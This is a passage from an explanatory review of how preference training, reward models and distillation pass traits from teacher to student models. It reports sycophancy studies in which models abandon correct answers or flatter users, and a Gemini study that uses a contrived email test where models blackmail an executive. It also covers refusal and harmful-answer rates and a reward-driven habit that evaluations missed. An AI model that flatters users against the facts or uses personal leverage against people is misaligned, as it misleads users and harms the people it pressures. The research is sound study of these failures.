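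By this measure, Qwen3 32B is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B. A student trained only on pairs contrasting the two models gave in 35 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, the student's rate fell to 0.6 per cent, far below its rate before training, although the texts were the same.

They also trained 15 students on pairs from other combinations of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the students' rates. Six other methods that compare preferred and rejected responses raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did, while SFT on the preferred responses alone raised it less than half as much. These results fit the formula above, in which the student learns from the difference between the teachers rather than from either one.

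Almost nothing in the data looks sycophantic. Only 4 per cent of the pairs contain more than one turn, and a user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. A judge model classified 5.9 per cent of preferred responses and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's position. The researchers removed up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method had linked to sycophancy, and the student remained about as sycophantic as before. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

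The test may partly measure instruction following, because several of the objections are also commands, such as "Correct yourself immediately". A 32B model follows instructions better than a 0.6B model, so the student may have partly learned to follow instructions, which developers want.

Tulu 3 shows that the choice of preference pairs can determine whether DPO raises or lowers sycophancy. Its official DPO stage slightly lowered sycophancy. When the researchers kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen3 models, DPO made the same SFT checkpoint more than twice as sycophantic.

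### How much sycophancy exists before DPO

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested three open models at every training stage with three benchmarks. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the second how often it adopts a user's stated opinion, and the third how far it flatters or shields people who ask for personal advice. The table gives percentage scores for the two models that the other studies also used.

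| | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, abandons a correct answer | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Olmo 3 7B, adopts the user's opinion | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, flatters or shields the user | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B, abandons a correct answer | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B, adopts the user's opinion | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
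| Tulu 3 8B, flatters or shields the user | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, including those for the third model, SmolLM3, the SFT checkpoint already had at least 92 per cent of the model's score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four cases, by 4.2 points on average.

Three of those four cases are Olmo 3's. On the benchmark closest to the exam-question test, DPO raised Olmo 3's score and lowered Tulu 3's, as in the other study. But Olmo 3's score rose by 3 points here and by 20 in the other study. The questions were different, the objections here escalated to citing sources, and Olmo 3 was already abandoning 60 per cent of its correct answers before DPO. Whether DPO looks like the main cause or a minor one therefore depends a good deal on how hard the user pushes.

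The 92 per cent figure also makes SFT look more important than it is, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would still score about 50 per cent on the opinion benchmark. Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint scores 85 per cent as high as the final model, but its margin above 50 is only 68 per cent as large. Olmo 3's largest increase on that benchmark, 11.7 points, came from reinforcement learning after DPO, a stage that neither side of the argument had blamed.

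Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each dataset activates a direction associated with sycophancy in the model's activations. SFT and preference data scored about the same on average, and SFT supplied far more examples (17 times as many for Olmo 3). They conclude that SFT gives the model more exposure to sycophancy. But DPO learns from the difference between paired responses, so a dataset's average score is a poor guide to its effect. They also found that preferred responses score higher than rejected ones in all three models.

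They also point out that models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data. Some apparent effects of SFT could therefore come from another company's preference training, through the data its models wrote.

Evidence from inside the network also suggests that post-training builds on something that was there before it. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied prompts in which the user states a wrong answer before the model replies. Attention heads are small components that move information between positions in the text, and the researchers looked for the ones that carry the user's opinion to the point where the model answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off a few of these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions.

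Seven of the instruct model's ten strongest opinion heads were also among the base model's top ten. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of these ten heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a scale where 1 means that a head alone accounts for the changed answer. The heads that retrieve the answer itself hardly changed. So post-training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism in this model, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of the later stages.

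This finding doesn't apply directly to the 12 and 32 per cent above. Chen and colleagues found that a model's response to a vague objection such as "Are you sure?" relies on a largely different set of heads, which suppress the original answer. Most of the objections in the Olmo 3 experiment name no alternative answer, and the comparison with the base model covered only stated opinions.

### Judges with preferences of their own

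Developers build a reward model by further training a language model to give scores. The reward model therefore reflects that language model's existing leanings as well as the judgements recorded in the preference data.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked each to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, the top answer was a form of "Love" for a Gemma-based model and "Freedom" for a Llama-based one, although the same developer had trained both on the same judgements.

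Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher ranks to words about agency, such as "success" and "capability", and Gemma-based ones to words about communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect values rather than a bias toward certain words. The underlying Llama and Gemma models showed the same split in their word probabilities before and after instruction tuning.

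Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings to rule out differences in training. With 77,000 judgements, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000 judgements from another dataset, it largely closed, but a gap remained between a Qwen-based reward model and the other two.

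The researchers expect any model trained against such a reward to pick up these leanings, and the exponential formula is a reason to take small gaps in score seriously. But they didn't train a language model this way, and a preference for "freedom" affects the score most in one-word answers. In a long answer about tax law, accuracy and clarity would probably matter much more.

Siblings can therefore be affected by the base model under their reward model as well as by the one they share. Two developers could start from the same base and use the same human judgements, yet train towards different values because one built its reward model on Llama and the other on Gemma. A judge's scores can also pass on traits that nobody could see in the scores, but anyone who has the reward model can inspect it for the agency and communion bias.

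### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how a reward created a preference in commercial models. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced part of the habit to its training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, where it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures.

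Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, The Decoder's news report on OpenAI's findings. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, so it averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the other styles. A feedback loop in training had spread the habit to those styles, which produced the remaining third. OpenAI has since withdrawn the personality and removed the reward that encouraged the mentions.

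The company noticed the habit because goblins are conspicuous. It reports that, unlike most faults, the habit developed gradually without showing up in evaluations or training metrics. A model could acquire a preference for a particular airline in the same way, and users would have much less reason to find it odd.

### How far the starting model persists

In the exponential formula, training multiplies the starting model's probabilities rather than replacing them. A reward gap that raises an option's probability from 55 to 90 per cent would raise that of an option starting at 5 per cent to only 28 per cent. Models with different starting probabilities should therefore remain somewhat different even after identical preference training.

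Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, tested this with a task about polite speech. In a typical case, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted. The model chooses among eight descriptions, from "terrible" to "amazing", including evasive ones such as "not amazing". The researchers then fitted a formula from cognitive science, in which the value of a reply $u$ is

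$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\, U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\, U_{\text{pre}}(u).$$

The three terms measure how well the reply conveys the true rating, how good it makes the listener feel, and how well it presents the speaker as having a certain balance of honesty and kindness. The weights $\omega$ show how the model trades them off.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO. With every pairing of dataset and method, the Qwen model put more weight on information than the Llama model did. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on information, while training on HH-RLHF led to more weight on the listener's feelings. The choice between DPO and PPO mattered less for most of the weights. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training.

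Murthy and colleagues suggest that the base model and its pretraining data may matter more than the dataset or the algorithm. Their experiment shows only that the starting model matters, because both models had already been through their developers' post-training. They also trained for only one pass over the data, and their PPO reward model had been trained on parts of both datasets, which would make the datasets and algorithms look more alike than they are.

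Models that share a base can still start preference optimisation from different points if their SFT data differed. The WildChat and Alpaca versions of Llama-3-3B would be an example, and training both on the same preference data could leave much of the difference between them.

Training from the same starting point can still produce different results. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) ran reinforcement learning 60 times from the same small chat model, Qwen3.5-2B, with the same prompts in the same order. Most prompts asked the model about itself or posed moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model rated itself from 0 to 9, without being given any criteria, and this rating was the reward. Thirty runs used one wording of the rating question, and the other thirty used another.

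Every run produced a different result. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5 and denied having feelings. Afterwards, some versions claimed to have feelings, one called itself Llama-3, and another called itself the Guardian Angel of China. Runs with the same wording differed only in their random seeds, so small chance differences early in training must have grown. This is expected when a model judges its own outputs, because a tendency that arises by chance can affect both what it writes and what it rewards.

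Zhong calls the experiment a toy project, and many of the trained versions tended to answer "Yes" to any question, so their claims to have feelings are hard to interpret. Commercial developers use fixed checks or separate judges for most rewards. A fixed judge would push every run towards the same answers, so chance would have less effect except where the judge scores different answers equally.

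## What distillation from reasoning traces changes in the student

Teaching a model to reason by reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek used about 142,000 GPU hours to train R1 and its forerunner R1-Zero, but only 5,000 to create the examples it used to teach smaller models to reason. Developers therefore distill traces to give a student the teacher's way of solving problems. However, supervised fine-tuning trains the student on everything in the text, and a trace contains far more text than an answer.

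### How DeepSeek made its distilled models

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the procedure:

1. DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with RLVR alone. The result, R1-Zero, reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read.
2. The company collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct traces and had people and another model rewrite them in a conversational style. It trained the base model on these, then applied more reinforcement learning.
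3. The resulting checkpoint wrote several solutions to each of many problems. DeepSeek kept the correct ones and discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 examples.
4. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks. Some came from the SFT data of DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary chat model.
5. It fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on the whole set for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

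These 800,000 examples are older than the finished R1, although DeepSeek describes them as R1's outputs. DeepSeek made R1 by training DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same examples, then running a final round of reinforcement learning that included rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. The six students did not get that final round, so if R1 refuses a request and a student complies, the missing training may be the reason.

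DeepSeek partly designed the style of the traces. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I", because the company thought users would find that more engaging. DeepSeek warns that the vivid reasoning reflects its own engineering, not a human-like mind. For general requests, it asked for thinking that starts from who the user is and what they may need without saying so, a habit that a student trained on these traces also learns.

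The students also started from different kinds of checkpoint:

| Student | Starting checkpoint | Kind of checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Base model specialised in mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model specialised in mathematics |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | General base model |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | General base model |
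| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | General base model |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Finished assistant |

The 7B student is best compared with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, its closest sibling, because the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never had the extra mathematics training. The 70B student had already been through Meta's post-training before distillation, so some of its preferences may come from that training.

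### Why the traces dominate training

The SFT loss adds up over every token of a response. DeepSeek's examples average 5,355 tokens, but the company gives no split between trace and answer. Suppose that a typical example has 5,000 tokens of reasoning and 300 of answer. If every token contributes equally, the teacher's deliberation accounts for

$$\frac{5000}{5000 + 300} \approx 94\%$$

of the loss. The real share could well be higher, because an answer mostly restates what the trace has worked out and is therefore easier to predict. With an average loss of 0.6 per token in the trace and 0.2 in the answer, the trace's share is 98 per cent.

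The trace also determines much of the answer. One of DeepSeek's examples asks for a short poem with a given last line about tentacles. Before the poem begins, the trace mentions octopuses and squids, sets the poem undersea, discusses a possible treasure hunt and specifies a simple rhyme scheme. The student trains on these choices of taste as well as on the poem. Similarly, a trace about laptops might conclude that the user cares most about reliability, which leaves only a few brands to recommend.

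But most of the reasoning in this dataset has nothing to do with preferences. Mathematics and code make up 75 per cent of the examples and, because their traces are long, about 92 per cent of the tokens. General requests make up 22 per cent of the examples but only 6 per cent of the tokens. If a student picks up its teacher's political or brand preferences from this data, it must learn them from the general requests or from text about other subjects.

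### What students take over

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, tried to trace each sentence of a distilled model's output to the teacher or to the original student. They had three distilled models answer competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. They then fed each response back into the teacher, the original student and the distilled model, and recorded how probable each model found each sentence. For a sentence of $n$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, they used the geometric mean,

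$$p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln p_k\right),$$

so that long and short sentences are comparable. The pattern of the three probabilities decides the label. The numbers in this table are invented to show how.

| Label | Teacher | Original student | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the teacher | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| From the student | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Boosted by distillation | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
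| Shared by all three | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

On average, sentences from the teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 per cent of the output. The teacher's sentences were most common near the start of a response, where the model analyses the question and plans what to do. In the two models that DeepSeek distilled, the teacher's sentences were also more common in correct answers, while boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones.

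The boosted share is probably somewhat inflated because all the sentences come from the distilled model. That model tends to generate sentences to which it assigns high probability, so almost any change in its probabilities would make some of them look boosted. The share from the teacher is less affected because it depends on comparing the other two models.

This pattern could matter for preferences if it holds outside mathematics. The opening of a trace establishes what the question is about and which considerations count. A student that adopts the teacher's framing there might therefore reach the teacher's choice, even if most of the later sentences were its own. Liu, Yan and colleagues didn't test this, but their method would work just as well on recommendations or moral dilemmas.

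They also used the labels to choose training data. For each question, they picked the response with the most teacher-like sentences, which raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.5 points over a random pick. This gives developers a reason to train on the text where the teacher differs most from the student, and some of those differences may be unrelated to skill.

Evidence from inside the models suggests that distillation adds a fairly small number of new features to a large stock of old ones. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen models with their R1-distilled versions at three sizes. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for two models at once. Each feature has a separate output vector for each model, and the relative size of the two vectors shows where the feature belongs. If $d_{\text{base}}$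 and $d_{\text{dist}}$ are the sizes, the score is

$$\frac{d_{\text{dist}}}{d_{\text{base}} + d_{\text{dist}}},$$

which is 0.5 for a feature that both models use equally and close to 1 for one that only the distilled model has.

Most features scored about 0.5. Those near 1 included features for self-reflection, which often fire on the word "Wait", and for checking a calculation. Removing reasoning features that leaned towards the distilled model made words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" much less likely there, but hardly affected the base model. Strengthening one self-reflection feature lengthened a distilled model's reply about the next number after 1, 2, 3 from 289 to 970 words. (The original reply had given the answer as 6.)

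These features concern how a model reasons. Half of the crosscoder's training text was R1's traces on mathematics, science and code, so the search was well suited to finding reasoning habits such as "Wait" but could easily have missed a new attitude to immigration. The result still fits the evidence from sycophancy and personas, where post-training mostly strengthened mechanisms the base model already had.

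Copying a teacher's style can also harm the student. In separate experiments, researchers fine-tuned various students on other models' answers to Alpaca's everyday prompts. The students mostly kept their scores on tests with short answers, but some did much worse on mathematics that needs long reasoning. Qwen models got worse even when the answers came from the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so imitating a weak teacher can't be the whole explanation.

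The researchers think the students had adopted a way of reasoning they were bad at. Their best evidence is that a little training on the students' own earlier answers, again to unrelated prompts, usually restored most of the lost ability. Beginning a reply with some of the original model's text also helped. In another test, they mixed two kinds of training data under different labels, and the damage appeared only under the label attached to the other model's answers.

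By contrast, R1's students improved at mathematics, probably because 600,000 worked solutions gave them plenty of practice in the new style. The experiments still suggest that a style learned from a teacher can be shallow and tied to context. If preferences learned from a teacher behave the same way, a student might show the teacher's preferences inside a reasoning trace and its own elsewhere, and brief further training might remove the teacher's preferences.

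### Distilled models and their siblings

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all six R1 students with their undistilled counterparts. The researchers, from the telecommunications company China Unicom, asked each model risky questions in Chinese and measured how often it refused and how often it gave a harmful answer. The table shows percentages.

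| Student | Counterpart | Refusals: counterpart | Refusals: student | Harmful: counterpart | Harmful: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 59.0 | 59.0 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 64.2 | 60.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.7 | 59.4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63.9 | 59.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 63.7 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
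| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 52.5 | 55.1 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| Average | | 60.7 | 59.4 | 5.6 | 3.1 |

Zhang and colleagues present this as a comparison of models before and after distillation, and conclude that distillation generally weakens safety. But only the 70B student started from the model in the second column. The other five started from base models that had never been through the Instruct versions' post-training. When Qwen-14B refuses less often than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, distillation may not have removed any safety training, because the student never had Alibaba's.

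In the only true comparison of a model before and after distillation, refusals rose and harmful answers halved. The researchers suggest that Llama had been trained on little Chinese text and learned from the Chinese examples in DeepSeek's data. That is plausible, but it would make the 70B result a poor guide to what distillation does in English.

The averages can also be misleading. Most of the fall in harmful answers comes from the two small mathematics models, whose counterparts did badly to begin with. The percentages imply about 460 questions, so the increases for Qwen-14B and Qwen-32B amount to six and four answers, respectively.

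The average refusal rate also hides a change in what the models refuse. On questions about discrimination, all six students refused less often than their counterparts, and the average fell from about 30 to 24 per cent. On questions in the benchmark's "violation of values" category, which includes violence and pornography, the average rose from about 83 to 85 per cent. This pattern is closer to a difference in preference than a change in the overall rate is, because the students are not simply more or less willing to refuse. The share of replies that the researchers counted as responsible, with some positive guidance for the user, also fell from 55.6 to 50.7 per cent.

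R1 and DeepSeek-V3 both come from DeepSeek-V3-Base. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave each model 200 harmful requests in plain form. A safety classifier flagged 30 per cent of R1's replies and 18 per cent of V3's. The gap was largest for chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where it flagged 46.4 per cent of R1's replies and 3.6 per cent of V3's. The two models had equal rates on harassment.

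This result is the opposite of the Chinese one, in which the average rate of harmful answers fell. The tests differ in language, questions and judge, and R1 went through reinforcement learning as well as SFT on traces. Neither study supports a general claim that reasoning traces make a model more or less harmful.

The R1 family offers little evidence about how distillation affects tastes, opinions and attitudes to risk. *DeepSeek-R1* reports only reasoning benchmarks for the distilled models, and refusals reveal little about what a model favours when every option is acceptable. Olmo 3 Think also learned from other models' traces, but it later went through DPO and RLVR, so its results on gambles and harmless options can't be attributed to distillation alone.

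### R1's values in English and Chinese

A student can learn different values from the same teacher depending on the language of the traces. Marjanović and colleagues gave R1 the Defining Issues Test, which presents a moral dilemma and asks for ratings of twelve considerations that might bear on it. Scores run from 0 to 100, where low scores are associated with self-interest, middle scores with social convention and high scores with universal principles. R1 scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese.

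R1's reasons also differed by language, with more weight on collective harm, professional duty and social norms in Chinese, and on individual needs and personal trust in English. One dilemma was whether an invented country, Auroria, should share its clean-energy technology with a hostile neighbour. In its Chinese answer, R1 referred to China's own commitment to international cooperation, although there was no mention of China in the question.

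In earlier work with the same test, GPT-4 had a gap in scores about as large as R1's, with about 56 in English and 49 in Chinese. Text in the two languages contains different assumptions, and any model trained on both is likely to reflect them. R1 also adapted to Indian traditions when asked in Hindi, a language DeepSeek had not trained it to reason in. DeepSeek's training may have strengthened the effect, since it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, but the test can't show whether it did.

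On a separate set of questions about cultural values, R1 typically reasoned for 500 to 700 tokens in English but often wrote no trace in Chinese. Its Chinese answers favoured hierarchy and group loyalty more strongly than its English answers. That may be because the question was in Chinese, or because R1 answered without reasoning first.

### Training on traces and thinking before answering

Almost every comparison of a distilled model with an ordinary one has the same problem. The distilled model was trained on a teacher's reasoning traces, and it also now generates reasoning before it answers. Either difference could change its choices.

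To separate the two, researchers can test both models with thinking on and with thinking off. Suppose that these are the shares of trials in which each model picks option $A$:

| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Undistilled sibling | 50% | 55% |
| Distilled student | 60% | 80% |

The usual comparison sets the sibling with thinking off against the student with thinking on, and finds a gap of 30 points. Of these, 10 come from training on traces, since they are there even when the student doesn't think. Another 5 come from thinking, since the undistilled sibling shows them too. The remaining part is the interaction,

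$$80 - 60 - 55 + 50 = 15,$$

which appears only when the student thinks in the way that distillation taught it. In this invented case, two thirds of the difference would vanish if the student answered straight away, because only the 10 points from training on traces would remain.

This test is hard to run. Researchers can stop a distilled model from thinking by inserting the end-of-trace marker right after the opening one. But R1's students rarely saw an empty trace in training, except after simple messages such as "hello", and that alone may make their answers odd. An undistilled model can think if the prompt asks for it, but it will usually write a shorter trace of a different kind. One remedy is to paste the same trace into both models and compare their choices. Any difference must then come from the weights, not the text of the reasoning.

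It would also help to train a third model on the same examples with the traces deleted. In a similar test, part of the experiments on borrowed style, researchers trained Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without thinking, on another model's answers alone, then switched thinking on for the test. These models lost much less of their mathematical ability than models trained with traces. Leaving out the traces seems to protect the way a model reasons, though it might not protect the preferences in its answers.

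Olmo 3 Think and Instruct share Think's SFT stage, so both learned from the same reasoning traces, though they are easily mistaken for a distilled model and an ordinary one. Their different choices between gambles can't be due to only one of them having seen traces. Thinking before the answer is a more likely cause, as are the later training stages.

Reasoning alone can change the preferences a model expresses. Mazeika and colleagues report that a model's exchange rates between lives move much closer to 1 when it reasons before choosing. The weights are the same in both conditions, so training can't explain the change. The model may favour one group of people less once it has written out its reasons, or it may respond more to the number of lives, which would also bring the rates closer to 1.

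A distilled student could therefore look more even-handed than its sibling simply because it thinks before answering. In that case, its underlying leaning might return whenever a user turns thinking off.

A trace may also sometimes follow a choice instead of producing it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut short the traces of R1's Qwen students and made the models answer immediately. On school mathematics in English and other widely used languages, the 32B student solved about a fifth of the problems with no trace. As the researchers restored more of the trace, the student gave many of the newly correct answers before the trace had stated them. This hardly ever happened on competition problems.

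A choice between two running shoes needs no calculation, so it may be more like the easy problems. Researchers could check by cutting a trace after its first tenth and forcing the student to choose. If the student already picks the brand it would have picked at the end, the rest of the trace is mostly justification, and the preference must come from the weights or the opening sentences.

### When the student writes the text

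In another form of distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher only scores them. At each position in the student's text, training compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token $v$, and reduces

$$\sum_v p_S(v) \ln \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)},$$

where $p_S$ is the student's probability and $p_T$ the teacher's. SFT on the teacher's text has a similar aim with the roles reversed. On average it reduces

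$$\sum_v p_T(v) \ln \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}.$$

Both quantities are zero when the two models agree exactly, but they measure disagreement differently. Suppose the teacher recommends two brands equally often and the student recommends the first 99 per cent of the time. The quantity that SFT reduces is 1.61, because the student gives almost no probability to half of what the teacher writes. The quantity that scoring reduces is only 0.64, because the teacher could also have written nearly everything the student writes. A small student can't match its teacher everywhere, so scoring may leave it with a stronger preference than the teacher had.

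Scoring also changes which text the student learns from. A trace dataset is entirely in the teacher's wording, whereas a student that writes its own text starts from its own wording and moves away from it gradually. Suppose that at some point the teacher would write "Wait" 30 per cent of the time and the student 1 per cent. With SFT, the word appears there in 30 of every 100 training examples. If scoring uses only the tokens that the student actually writes, the word comes up once in 100 attempts, but then gets a large bonus of $\ln 30 \approx 3.4$. Some researchers hope that such methods will do less damage to the student's own way of reasoning.

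The student can still pick up the teacher's preferences this way. If it starts to recommend Firefox where the teacher would have recommended Chrome, the teacher gives that token a low score and training pushes the student towards Chrome. Scoring may even transfer such preferences efficiently, because it corrects the student at the points where its own preference appears.

RLVR has no teacher at this stage. R1-Zero earned reward for a correct final answer in the right format, and DeepSeek placed no constraint on how it reasoned. The word "wait" was almost absent from its traces at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. A student of R1 learns the same habit directly from R1's traces. A reward for correct mathematics is not directly related to brands or politics, so any change in those preferences would have to be a side effect.

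Even so, a model trained only by RLVR may have learned from other models' outputs before that training. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base included a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out earlier exposure to reasoning traces, DeepSeek also ran RLVR on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. That version solved 22.3 per cent of the 2024 problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 7.9 per cent for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. The model could therefore learn to reason at greater length without copying a reasoning model.

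DeepSeek trained two models from Qwen2.5-32B that are almost ideal for studying how distillation affects preferences. One was trained on reasoning traces from another model, the other with more than 10,000 steps of RLVR. Both reason before they answer. DeepSeek compared them only on reasoning benchmarks. The distilled model scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME problems and 62.1 per cent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 47.0 and 55.0 per cent for the RLVR model. Giving both models and the base the same forced choices about brands, policies and gambles would show much more directly how the teacher's traces affect preferences.

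## Why a teacher's traits survive the filtering of its outputs

Developers who distil a teacher usually want its skills but not all of its habits. They can delete the responses that show an unwanted habit and train the student on the rest, as Olmo 3's developers did with reasoning traces that reflected Chinese political values. Recent experiments suggest that the student often picks up the habit anyway. Training on a different model's answers to the same prompts can work much better.

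The main experiments come from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had found that Gemini behaves much the same after SFT alone as after all of post-training. The SFT data therefore seemed the right place to remove unwanted behaviour, but filtering them worked surprisingly badly. In June 2026 the team published a study of why this happened.

### Three traits of Gemini

The team chose three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT and Olmo 3 does not: date confusion, blackmail and negative emotion.

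Date confusion means doubting that the year is 2026. The team gave the model 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026 and counted the responses that expressed this doubt in either the reasoning or the answer. The team measured blackmail with a contrived test in which the model handles a company's emails and learns of an executive's affair, which it could use as leverage. For both traits, the score is the percentage of responses that a judge model flags.

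In the test for negative emotion, a user keeps telling the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the negative emotion in its replies from 0 to 10. This is a version of a test in *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026), which scored 4,000 responses from each of nine models. After eight turns on an unsolvable number puzzle, more than 70 per cent of conversations with Google's open model Gemma 3 27B reached a score of 5 or more, compared with less than 1 per cent for every model from another developer. Gemma's highest-scoring replies broke down into capital letters and sad faces.

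Soligo and colleagues also had base models and the assistants made from them continue the same response openings. After a calm opening, 6 per cent of the post-trained Gemma's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 2 per cent of its base model's and none of the post-trained Qwen's or OLMo's. The three base models were broadly similar, so post-training seems to have created most of the difference between the families.

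### Keeping the prompts and changing the author

To find where a trait came from, Google DeepMind kept the prompts fixed, changed which model had written the responses, retrained the student and measured again. The student was the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash. The prompts were 10,000 random ones from Olmo 3's SFT data, and the team prepared four sets of responses to them:

- the original ones, by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1;
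- new ones by Gemini 3.1 Pro;
- new ones by Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot;
- new ones by GLM 5.1, another Chinese model.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but not when it trained on the original Olmo responses. The base model and prompts were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the responses. The results for Kimi and GLM fit this pattern, since students tended to show more of a trait when their teacher did.

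The students doubted the date less often than their teachers but blackmailed more often. A teacher's score is therefore a guide to the direction of the change but not its size.

Olmo 3 is a slightly awkward comparison for blackmail because it almost never identifies the opportunity and may not be capable enough. This matters less for the Gemini student trained on Olmo's data, which identified the opportunity only slightly less often than the other students but was the least likely to attempt blackmail once it had.

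Negative emotion followed a different pattern. It fell when the team moved from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, but which model had answered them made little difference. The pretrained model also seemed to matter, since Gemini trained on Olmo's data scored well above Olmo trained on the same data. This seems to conflict with Soligo and colleagues' finding that base models were similar, but they tested Gemma rather than Gemini and measured continuations of a given text rather than whole conversations.

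The team also mixed the two sets by choosing at random between Gemini's response and Olmo's for each prompt. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the responses. The blackmail results were noisier, and blackmail seemed to require a smaller share of Gemini responses. Neither trait depended on one or two examples, because random mixing would then have produced sudden jumps.

### Deleting prompts and replacing responses

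The team next looked for smaller groups of prompts that might be responsible. For date confusion, it tried the 734 prompts where either model's response mentioned a date. For blackmail, it tried the 540 where either response involved role-play. It then trained the student on four versions of the data for each group. The results had the same pattern for both traits:

| The small group of prompts | All other prompts | The trait |
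|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Appears |
| Deleted | Olmo's responses | Stays absent |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Disappears |
| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Remains |

The last two rows show the central finding. Replacing Gemini's responses to 5 or 7 per cent of the prompts removed the trait, but deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that, without any role-play examples, the student would blackmail at a rate $b$, which it generalises from the rest of the data. Suppose also that $n$ role-play examples would on their own teach a rate $q$, and that the generalisation counts for as much as $k$ examples. The student then ends up at

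$$\frac{kb + nq}{k + n}.$$

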